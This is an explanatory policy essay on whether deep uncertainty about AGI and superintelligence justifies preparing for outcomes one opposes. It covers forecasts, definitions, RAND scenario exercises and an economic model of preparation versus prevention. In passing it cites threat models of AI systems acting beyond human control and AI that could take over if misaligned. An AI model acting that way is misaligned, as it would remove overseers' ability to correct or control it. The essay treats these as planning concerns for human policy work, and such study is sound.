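# Does uncertainty about AI justify preparing for outcomes one opposes?

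## The argument and the terms it depends on

Several of the largest AI companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match people at most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass them. Nobody knows whether or when either will arrive. Some legislators, researchers and campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence outright, while others are planning what governments should do if it arrives. The planners usually argue that because no one knows where AI is heading, a society should prepare for several futures, including some it would rather prevent. Critics reply that preparing for such a future may help bring it about, make it look inevitable, or make those who prepare complicit in it.

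Suppose an official thinks nobody should build superintelligence, and her minister asks her to write the government's plan for its arrival, covering who takes charge, which systems to protect first, and what to tell the public. If she refuses, either nobody writes the plan or someone who doesn't share her view does. If she agrees, she will spend months working out how the country would cope with something she thinks should never be built, and her colleagues may read the finished plan as a sign that the government has accepted superintelligence.

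The official is invented, but real people hold both halves of her position. The campaigner Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill in the British parliament in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. Governments already plan for advanced AI. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, co-hosted a workshop on the subject, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote up the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The historian Bess (2020) did roughly what the minister wants the official to do in *Plan B for Strong AI*. He had argued earlier in his book that humankind should not build such machines, and then considered what might follow if somebody built one anyway: whether a single dominant power would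 emerge, whether it would be benevolent, and how people would relate to the new "machine-beings" if no such power emerged.

### AGI and superintelligence

How much the plan has to cover depends on what the minister means by AGI. The term means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) defines it as "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks", which also includes AI that surpasses people. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

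Campaigners for a ban often add conditions to the definition of superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* adds full autonomy and the power to overcome a country's security institutions, and Miotti adds that no human can control it. If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, the official could put very little in a plan for living alongside it, whereas if the word refers only to capability, whether people could control it remains an open question. She and her minister could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the plan makes sense, because they define the word differently.

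There may also be no clear day when AGI or superintelligence arrives. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI unknown and perhaps unknowable, and expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether or not companies cross it. In *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, an ITWeb columnist doubts that there is one thing to measure, since "superintelligence" lumps together speed, recall, reasoning and sound judgement. A plan that takes effect only when superintelligence arrives could therefore go unused for a long time after it was first needed.

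### The argument in six steps

Two more terms need fixing first. Preparation is action taken now that reduces the harm of an outcome if it happens. Prevention is action taken now that makes the outcome less likely. The argument that the minister would probably put to his official then runs like this:

1. The path of AI is uncertain.
2. Some of the possible outcomes are bad, and we oppose them.
3. Some preparations would reduce the harm of those outcomes.
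4. Those preparations must start before we know whether the outcome is coming.
5. Preparing does not make the outcome much more likely, and does not otherwise wrong us or others.
6. So we should prepare.

Uncertainty supports less of this argument than people who appeal to it tend to suppose. It supports step 1 and, combined with a fact about lead times, step 4. If a response team takes five years to recruit and train, and clear warning would come only two years ahead, the work has to begin before the warning. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will* gives an example from nuclear history. If the 1983 standoff had happened in 1945, before decades of cold war had produced any safety infrastructure, the world probably would not have survived it.

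The other premises need support from something other than uncertainty. Step 2 is partly a value judgement, and doubt about dates can't settle whether superintelligence would be bad. Step 3 is a claim about particular measures, and somebody has to check each one. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on what happens if AI takes over much of scientific research, recommends preparing now for a wide range of problems and opportunities beyond alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). In a forum discussion of the paper, the commenter Greg Colbourn objected that it assumes people can control a superintelligence, which nobody has established. If he is right, many preparations fail at step 3, however uncertain the future is. Step 3 also ignores how much money and attention a measure takes. A measure can take far too much of both and reduce harm only a little,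 so anyone who uses the argument in earnest has to read "reduce the harm" as "reduce it by enough to be worth the money and attention".

The case for preparing depends little on uncertainty. If someone proved tomorrow that superintelligence would arrive in 2035, steps 1 and 4 would be unnecessary, and the case would if anything get stronger. The official would still have to find out which measures work and whether any of them wrongs somebody.

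Most of the dispute over preparing for unwanted futures concerns step 5, which combines a causal claim with a moral one. The causal claim, that preparing leaves the odds of the outcome roughly unchanged, can be false. In an interview published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, Mitre discusses calls for a crash programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. He grants that it makes sense for anyone worried about losing the lead, but says it might spur China to race and so worsen the instability that also worries him. The moral claim is that preparing does no wrong apart from its effect on the odds. Some critics think that planning for a wrong makes the planner complicit in it. Others are concerned with what frightened governments do to their own citizens. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns of emergency powers and suspended freedoms that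 people regret once the fear has passed. That warning applies to bans as much as to contingency plans, so it gives the official no particular reason to prefer one to the other.

### Who makes the argument

Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, makes one of the most modest versions of the argument. When the RAND interviewer asked him for the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, he answered, "To be honest, I don't know." He added that AGI is plausible and that its consequences would be so large that it is prudent to think them through. In their paper, he and the engineer Joel Predd do not predict whether AGI will come in a few years, in a few decades or never.

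In March 2025 Mitre put the same reasoning to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate's armed services committee. He asked what the government would do if a leading lab announced a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers on demand. He gave the senators five problems to plan around: the sudden emergence of a decisive weapon, a shift in the balance of power between states, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on their own beyond human control, and the instability of the AI race.

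Mitre does not call for stopping AGI anywhere in the testimony. He supplies a list of harms, which is half of step 2, and the official supplies the opposition. In the video that accompanies the testimony, Mitre says that readiness requires government to do three things: understand the current state of the technology, look for military uses and get the models into operators' hands, and have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control. The official could accept the first and third without much discomfort, but the second would make her department a customer of the companies whose goal she opposes. It may be good advice for somebody with no objection to AGI, but she would need an argument for it other than uncertainty.

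*Policy makers should plan for superintelligent AI, even if it never happens*, a 2023 essay in TyN Magazine, makes a bolder version of the argument, in which even a small chance of harm is enough to justify preparing. It argues that the possible harm warrants serious policy attention even if superintelligence is centuries off or never comes, because "a head start of hundreds of years might not be enough". Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, reasoned similarly when he told the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, that "a small probability of a very high consequence" deserves to be taken seriously. He added that part of the research community should work on it but not everybody needs to, a limit that people who borrow the argument tend to leave out.

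The two arguments share a slogan but rest on different premises. Mitre's argument requires AGI to be plausible. The TyN essay's requires only that nobody can rule superintelligence out, which is a much easier test to pass. It is arguably too easy, since a great many disasters pass it and no government can plan for them all. The essay's proposals are more restrained than its title. It wants governments to study how a superintelligence could do harm, protect the places through which it could do the most (biological laboratories, nuclear command systems), survey progress regularly, and carry the debate beyond technologists on social media. Most of this would cost little, and some of it would be useful against today's AI too.

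### Predicting, recommending, preparing, accepting, endorsing

Much of the suspicion that falls on people like the official comes from running together five acts that a person can perform separately.

A prediction is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. In 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in the same post he said society should not be handed over to AI and urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. These statements are consistent if the first is a prediction of where the present course leads and the rest is a call to change it.

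To recommend something is to say what people ought to do, but a recommendation written as a story can look like a prediction. The AI Futures Project, a research group, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a narrative. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which also describes dated events. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, an international consortium then holds AI at the level of top human experts for years, and the limits loosen after 2040 once researchers have confirmed that the systems are safe. An article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, explains that *Plan A* is a proposal, not a forecast. If nobody adopts the plan, the group expects a much grimmer outcome, with superintelligence possible as early as 2030. The plan recommends approaching superintelligence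 slowly, not banning it permanently, and the official might well reject that recommendation.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are a clear case of preparing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format. Participants receive a scenario, which is a possible future used to test plans, not a forecast. It presents an acute crisis for American security that is also a sign of movement toward a transformed world, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the group through its response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses a later exercise on biological threats to list things the government could build, such as better biological surveillance and early warning. Participants don't have to believe that the scenario will happen, or want it to.

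Accepting an outcome means ceasing to resist it, whether or not one thinks it good. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* reports that business strategists now discuss superintelligence as a matter of "when and how", no longer of "if". By itself, that is a confident prediction. It becomes acceptance when they stop asking whether anyone could or should prevent superintelligence. This change is easy to miss because, as the ITWeb columnist complains, questions about evidence and cost begin to sound like resistance to progress once a speaker presents AI as unstoppable.

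Endorsing an outcome goes further than accepting it, because it means judging that the outcome is good or ought to happen. Daniel Faggella hosts a podcast about what comes after humanity and how people should "define and create a worthy successor". Joel Predd, who wrote the paper with Mitre on AGI's security problems, was his guest in the episode *RAND's Joel Predd*. Faggella asks how to make a good successor to humanity, while Predd works on how a government gets through the transition. Appearing on the podcast does not commit Predd to Faggella's hopes.

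None of the five acts logically commits a person to any of the others. The official can predict superintelligence, recommend a ban, and prepare for the ban to fail without accepting or endorsing the result. Whether one act tends to lead to another depends on how people and institutions behave, so definitions can't settle it. A department that spends ten years planning for superintelligence might stop resisting it without anyone deciding to. That possibility belongs to the causal half of step 5.

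### Preparing to live with an outcome, and preparing to stop it

The word "preparing" also covers two kinds of work, and the official may find one much easier to stomach than the other.

She could prepare the country to live with superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar for AGI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, also plan for life with the technology, but they set a more hopeful goal, a world in which humans coexist with AI and keep meaningful control over their own affairs.

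Or she could prepare the means to stop it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The American think tank IFP, which cites their letter, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which are ways for each side to check that the other is keeping a deal. It also recommends that national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for verification. This work can start before any deal exists. Without the tools, a government that decided to seek a halt would have no way of knowing whether anyone else had halted. Only work of the first kind is preparation in the strict sense, since it reduces the harm if the outcome happens. Verification tools are a means of prevention that a government builds now so that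 it can use them later if needed.

Which kind of preparation deserves the effort depends heavily on how bad the official thinks superintelligence would be. The research institute MIRI holds that if researchers build it with anything like today's understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. On that view, plans for living with it are close to worthless, and only the means to stop it are worth having. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027* and of the newer plan, leaves more room for both kinds. He told the news outlet Axios (*First look*, 2026) that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems it brings. Miotti disagrees. He thinks slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction and only a prohibition would.

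Some measures can serve both to prevent an outcome and to prepare for it. The TyN Magazine essay suggests that governments set benchmarks in advance, perhaps require developers to report when they reach one, and draw up plans for what to do then. An official who opposes the outcome could adopt this rule with a clear conscience, but the rule doesn't specify the action. She would still have to decide whether to order the developer to stop, start protecting laboratories and command systems, or do both.

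## What the uncertainty shows and what it does not

The minister's argument starts from uncertainty, so the official first needs to know how much there is and what kind. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but can work out the odds exactly. The economist Frank Knight pointed out in 1921 that business people often have no such odds, because too few similar ventures have happened to estimate them from. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, informed people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes.

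AI is a case of deep uncertainty. Experts predict dates for AGI that are decades apart, and some doubt that AGI is a single event that could have a date. Many people still estimate probabilities, but each estimate reflects only one person's confidence. When two forecasters disagree, there are no past cases to show who is right.

### Ord's broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should hold broad AI timelines, with their probability spread over a wide range of years, rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons is that very well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median date of 2045 for the full automation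 of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that nearly everyone whose estimate falls outside it has judged the question less well.

Ord's other reason is that the forecasters are less sure than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AI very soon. Ord reproduces his current forecast for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance that the date is earlier and a 10% chance that it is later.

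Ord then divides the same forecast by American presidential term, which is closer to how a government plans. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the AI has a 28% chance of arriving during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% during all later terms combined. The next term is the most likely, but a planner who prepared only for that one would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord imagines a smart policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast a little but is a much better summary than "four years".

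Ord's own forecast is even broader, though its target is slightly different. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is already doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date they like best. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. He expects it to last until the events happen, when only crude and hurried responses will be left.

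People who oppose superintelligence can make the first mistake in either direction. The evidence supports neither a late date nor a very early one, but the official could favour a late date because it lets her put off a plan she finds distasteful, or a very early one because it makes everything except an emergency ban look pointless.

Ord recommends hedging. Governments should give the early arrival of transformative AI somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready for it, but they should also plan for later dates. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, the core technology may have changed, and China may have overtaken the West in chips, so a plan built around today's firms could be useless. Slow projects also keep more of their value than people assume. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts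 the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so writing the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same calculation applies to a response team that takes five years to train.

### Other forecasts, other definitions

In April 2026 RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field that compares expert surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power. Language models wrote most of the text, under the direction of researchers who checked it and removed false citations. The review finds that forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier across all these methods over the past five years. The dates remain far apart, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

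In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute released newer figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute surveys a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on short-range questions). The table shows these figures alongside Ord's and those in the RAND review.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
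| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, early 2026 | AI passes the site's own tests for AGI, a lower bar than many definitions | about 2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the pace of progress | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, given that AGI comes before 2100 | 2047 |
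| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same, with the same condition | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines take over all human labour in practice | 2116 |

The last two rows come from a single survey, and a change in the question moved the answer by 69 years. The institute's dates depend on a condition that people easily omit when quoting them. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance that agreement then comes by 2050 gives roughly 40%, so without the condition the median would be later.

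Differences in definitions and conditions therefore explain some of the gap between Kokotajlo and the panel, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also explain that track records can't settle the matter, because AGI hasn't happened and so no forecast of it has come true. AI researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but have no particular knowledge of the technology. In an analysis of 95 older predictions, the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

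Forecasters still change their minds. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. The review treats the change as a healthy sign and the difference as minor in practice, but three years is a long time for an official whose response team takes five years to train.

### What does not follow from not knowing

Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners work out what to do about a war over Taiwan before everyone agrees on the odds of one. Governments would likewise ask "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" instead of when AGI will arrive. That is sensible advice for somebody who has already decided to prepare, but the official hasn't, and asking how to prepare assumes that she should.

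The minister can't get her answer from uncertainty alone, because it is compatible with superintelligence never coming. Ord places 10% of his probability beyond the next hundred years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 20% chance that the century will end without agreement that AGI has arrived. A colleague who wants to spend nothing can cite these figures as honestly as the minister can cite the figures for early arrival.

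A government can't plan for every disaster it can't rule out, so it needs a reason beyond uncertainty to prepare for superintelligence in particular. That reason might be a more than negligible probability, combined with a grave harm, a long lead time and a measure that would help. The more burdensome the measure, the higher the probability must be.

A wide spread of possible dates for AGI can even be a reason against a particular measure. The RAND review concedes that many of the preparations it describes would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. Under long timelines, the changes in the world that Ord describes would make some of them obsolete. A programme that takes three years to set up and depends on the companies that lead the field in 2026 helps only if AGI arrives within a fairly narrow window.

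### The part that people decide

Ord's volcano analogy illustrates wishful thinking well, but it fits AI poorly because people cannot choose to stop an eruption, whereas they could choose to stop developing AI.

Some of the uncertainty about AI concerns facts. Nobody knows whether the present approach, given more computing power and data, is sufficient for AGI, and no government can decide that. Some of it concerns what people will choose, including whether investors keep funding AI, whether legislatures pass bills like Sobel's, and whether Washington and Beijing agree on limits. A forecaster who gives a single date has to combine both kinds of uncertainty. The 35% that Kokotajlo's numbers imply for the next presidential term presumably includes a guess about what that president will do.

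The RAND review shows how planning can overlook prevention. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that the current course of investment and improvement will continue. They list a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as things that could interrupt it, but they don't develop a future in which that happens. Backlash and regulation are deliberate, and regulation is what campaigners for a ban are working for. Anyone who treats the review's range of futures as complete will plan for superintelligence without considering a ban.

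The same researchers offer a partial remedy. They observe that officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't show them whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the dates would move under different policies. The official could ask for one set of dates if governments carry on as they are and another if several large countries pass a ban. If the two sets barely differ, prevention looks weak and preparation more pressing, whereas a difference of decades would support the ban.

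How much an official can influence this depends on where she works. An official in Washington or Beijing serves a government that could slow the leading companies directly. A small country with no large AI developer has little control over what foreign governments choose, though it can still lobby them and sign treaties.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat uncertainty about where AI is heading as a reason to think people can still steer it, which is nearly the opposite of the minister's conclusion. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They think that admitting how hard AGI is to predict leaves governments and companies some room to decide.

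### The sceptics' case against AGI

Some sceptics think there is no such thing as AGI for forecasters to date. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* describes AGI as an ill-defined concept, more a thought exercise than a practical research agenda, and says it distracts researchers and policymakers from nearer and clearer goals. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article, goes further and calls AGI an "illusion" in its subtitle.

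The best argument for this view is that AI's abilities develop unevenly. A system may write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning, so no single scale measures its progress toward human level. Sarma and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. But they reply that if AGI means doing every task at expert level, the definition is still coherent, and machines haven't met it yet. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that hikers climbing into a cloud can't say at which step they entered it, but they were right to rope themselves together beforehand. The vagueness of AGI weakens predictions of precise dates much more than it weakens the case for preparing.

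Tech Policy Press also cites a poll by AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, in which 77% of the experts put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This is a view about what researchers should work on, and someone could hold it and still expect AGI within ten years, as the official might.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticize the evidence for existential risk from AI more than the concept, which refers to the danger that AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, each read by at least two of the three. They found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points, and definitions of AI that relied on machine consciousness. They want policymakers to focus less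 on the worst conceivable outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society now, including the power of the largest technology companies.

This finding reflects badly on the journals, but it is weaker evidence about the forecasts in the table, most of which appeared later or outside journals. Bareis and his colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but their method excluded all three.

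Sceptics who make confident predictions face the same difficulty as the people they criticise. Fisher and Severini give an example from each side. The historian Henry Adams, extrapolating at first from coal extraction, expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of exponential curves, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. If long-range technological forecasting is as unreliable as the strongest sceptics maintain, nobody can be sure that AGI won't come.

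### High stakes and small probabilities

People who favour preparing usually tell sceptics that the probability needn't be large if the stakes are high. A mayor near a volcano doesn't have to think an eruption likely to want an evacuation route. They multiply the size of a loss by its probability, so a one in five chance of losing a thousand houses counts the same as losing two hundred for certain. This reasoning is hard to fault for probabilities of that size.

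Expected-loss reasoning goes wrong when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a person should live as if God exists, because even a slight chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Suppose somebody claims a one in a million chance that a certain AI project will kill all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, which would justify a great deal of spending. But nobody can tell that chance from one in a billion, which would make the expected loss eight lives. The conclusion depends on a made-up number. Someone else could make up an equally tiny chance that the preparations themselves cause the disaster, and conclude the opposite. In practice, according to the RAND review, appeals to catastrophic but remote risks can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

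The TyN Magazine essay is vulnerable to this objection because its argument requires only that nobody can rule out superintelligence. Ord's argument is not, at least on the question of arrival, because a one-in-five chance within five years is about the same as the probability in his volcano example. Even the more cautious Forecasting Research Institute panel thinks AGI is more likely than not this century.

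Those are the chances that the technology arrives, but the official needs to know the chance that her measure will matter. Take a plan for one specific event, such as a misaligned system attacking the power grid. Say there is a 20% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives while the plan is in force, that it attacks the grid in one of every hundred such cases, and that the plan works one time in ten. The plan then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being useful. These figures are invented, but every detail added to a scenario lowers the chance in the same way. High stakes are therefore a much stronger argument for broad measures, such as having people in government who understand the technology, than for elaborate plans for a single scenario.

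### Evidence from 2026

Sarma and colleagues name two developments that should make believers in long timelines reconsider: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by early October 2026, but both had come closer.

METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. According to the RAND review, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. By May 2026 it had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The review gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, puts it at four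 to four and a half months. If the shorter doubling time held, task length would grow from two working days to three working weeks in about three doublings, or a little over a year. It is far from certain to hold, because extrapolating a trend can't show where it will stop.

The evidence on automated research is harder to interpret. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But it used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervised the work. In a more independent check, published in July as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

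Claims about what AI can't do have gone out of date. The RAND review lists FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which the best systems remained well below expert level. In September the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared the tier saturated. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is some reason to treat 2050 as too late, though a high score can also reflect training aimed at the test.

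Sceptics about AI's economic effects have more evidence. The RAND review notes that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into gains across the sector. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, estimate that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The official can reasonably expect society to take a long time to absorb advanced AI, but she would find it harder to argue that the technology itself has stalled.

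## Working out whether preparation is worth its cost

Step 3 of the minister's argument requires measures that reduce the harm enough to justify their cost. Economists usually test this by adding what each plan costs to its expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) and choosing the plan with the lowest total. This total, called the plan's expected cost, is an average over possible futures, so the actual cost to the country will be higher or lower.

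The method is easier to follow if we start with a smaller outcome than superintelligence, because people disagree about whether any preparation would reduce the harm from superintelligence.

### An invented example

Suppose the official also opposes AI putting a large part of the workforce out of work within a few years. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation. This job loss has a 20% chance of happening, and would cost an unprepared country 100 units and a prepared one 60. Preparation, perhaps a wage-insurance scheme that the government can expand quickly, costs 3 units. The government could also spend 3 units on prevention, such as incentives for firms to keep their staff, which would lower the chance of the job loss to 14%.

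| Plan | Chance | Loss if it happens | Spending | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Prevention only | 14% | 100 | 3 | 17 |
| Preparation only | 20% | 60 | 3 | 15 |
| Both | 14% | 60 | 6 | 14.4 |

Doing both is cheapest, though it beats preparation alone by only 0.6. If the government had just 3 to spend, it should prepare.

The official can use this method without accepting the 20% estimate. Preparation saves 40 if the job loss happens and nothing if it doesn't, so it is worth its cost of 3 whenever the probability of job loss is above 3/40, or 7.5%. Forecasters who put the chance at 10% and 60% should both prepare, despite their disagreement, while one who puts it at 5% should not.

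The threshold depends on how well the preparation works. If the wage-insurance scheme has an even chance of working when the government needs it, the expected saving falls from 40 to 20 and the threshold doubles to 15%. Preparation would still be worth its cost at a probability of 20%, but not once prevention had lowered it to 14%.

The table also assumes that preparing doesn't affect the odds of mass job loss, which is the causal half of step 5. Preparing can still be worthwhile if that assumption is somewhat wrong. A prepared country's expected total is 3 plus 60 times the probability of mass job loss, which stays below the 20 expected without preparation until the probability passes about 28%. Preparing would therefore still be better than doing nothing if it raised the probability from 20% to 25%, though many opponents would hate to be responsible for that increase.

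### How preparation lowers the value of prevention

In the example, prevention cuts the chance of the job loss by 6 percentage points. Before subtracting its cost, that is worth 6 units to an unprepared country (6% of 100) but only 3.6 units to a prepared one (6% of 60), because the job loss would do less damage there.

At a price of 3, prevention is worth buying with or without preparation. At a price of 5, an unprepared country should still buy it, because its expected total falls from 20 to 19. But preparation alone lowers the total to 15, and adding prevention raises it to 16.4. A rational planner who can prepare will therefore drop prevention if it costs between 3.6 and 6. The chance of mass job loss then stays at 20% instead of falling to 14%, even though nobody has made a mistake or stopped opposing mass job loss.

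This is a reason other than complacency why preparation can crowd out prevention, and it also explains how prevention can crowd out preparation. Preparation is worth 8 units when the chance of the outcome is 20%, but only 5.6 units once prevention has cut that chance to 14%. A planner who can buy this prevention for 3 units should therefore drop any preparation that costs between 5.6 and 8 units.

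The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the standard terms for these two kinds of measure in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss and corresponds to preparation, while self-protection reduces its probability and corresponds to prevention. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey by Courbage, Rey and Treich of the economics that followed, gives sprinklers as an example of self-insurance and stronger locks as an example of self-protection. Good brakes are both, because they make a crash less likely and less severe. However, economists often use "prevention" for both kinds of measure.

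Ehrlich and Becker compared both with insurance that people buy from a company. They found that bought insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people who can get one cheaply want less of the other. Insurance may encourage self-protection, such as fitting better locks, if the insurer can see the locks and lowers the premium, but usually discourages it if the insurer can't see them. This is because insurance narrows "the differences between incomes in different states", according to a passage from the paper quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist. Someone who will be nearly as well off after a burglary as without one has little reason to buy a lock. The wage-insurance scheme likewise weakens the reason to prevent a loss when it cuts that loss from 100 to 60.

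*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies these ideas to whole countries, using the example of an island that floods every other year unless it builds dikes. With 6-foot dikes it floods every 6 years, and with 15-foot dikes every 11. The island can also stockpile food for the flood years. If it floods every other year, each dry year has to supply all the food for the next flood year, but if it floods every 11 years, each of the ten dry years has to supply only a tenth. Dikes therefore reduce the burden of stockpiling as well as the number of floods.

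Suppose one office builds the dikes, another runs the stockpile, and the two don't coordinate. If the stockpile is large enough to make a flood year as comfortable as a dry one, the dike office gains nothing by preventing floods, because it doesn't count the savings on food. In the simplest version of the model, it builds no dikes. Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard, since the country takes too much risk and bears the losses itself. They conclude that governments tend to focus too much on insurance and too little on improving the odds.

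That conclusion comes from a model, not from records of what governments did. The extreme result holds only if the stockpile makes up for the whole loss, which no wage-insurance scheme would do. Still, the official can easily apply the remedy by making somebody responsible for both budgets. If one ministry prepares for mass job loss and another tries to prevent it, neither will see the four totals in the table.

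Countries can fail to coordinate in a similar way. Courbage and colleagues report Kunreuther and Muermann's result that people whose safety depends partly on what their neighbours do underinvest in self-protection if they can't coordinate, because some of the benefit goes to the neighbours. A small country that spends 3 units on slowing AI might cut its own chance of mass job loss from 20% to 19.9%, which would be worth 0.1 units to it. Spending the same 3 units on wage insurance is worth 8. The country would have good reason to prepare even if every citizen preferred prevention.

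### Harm that preparation can't reduce

The example includes only quantified harm, but opponents of an outcome often object to something that no preparation would repair. Someone may think that mass job loss takes away people's independence, and that wage insurance would meet their material needs but leave them dependent.

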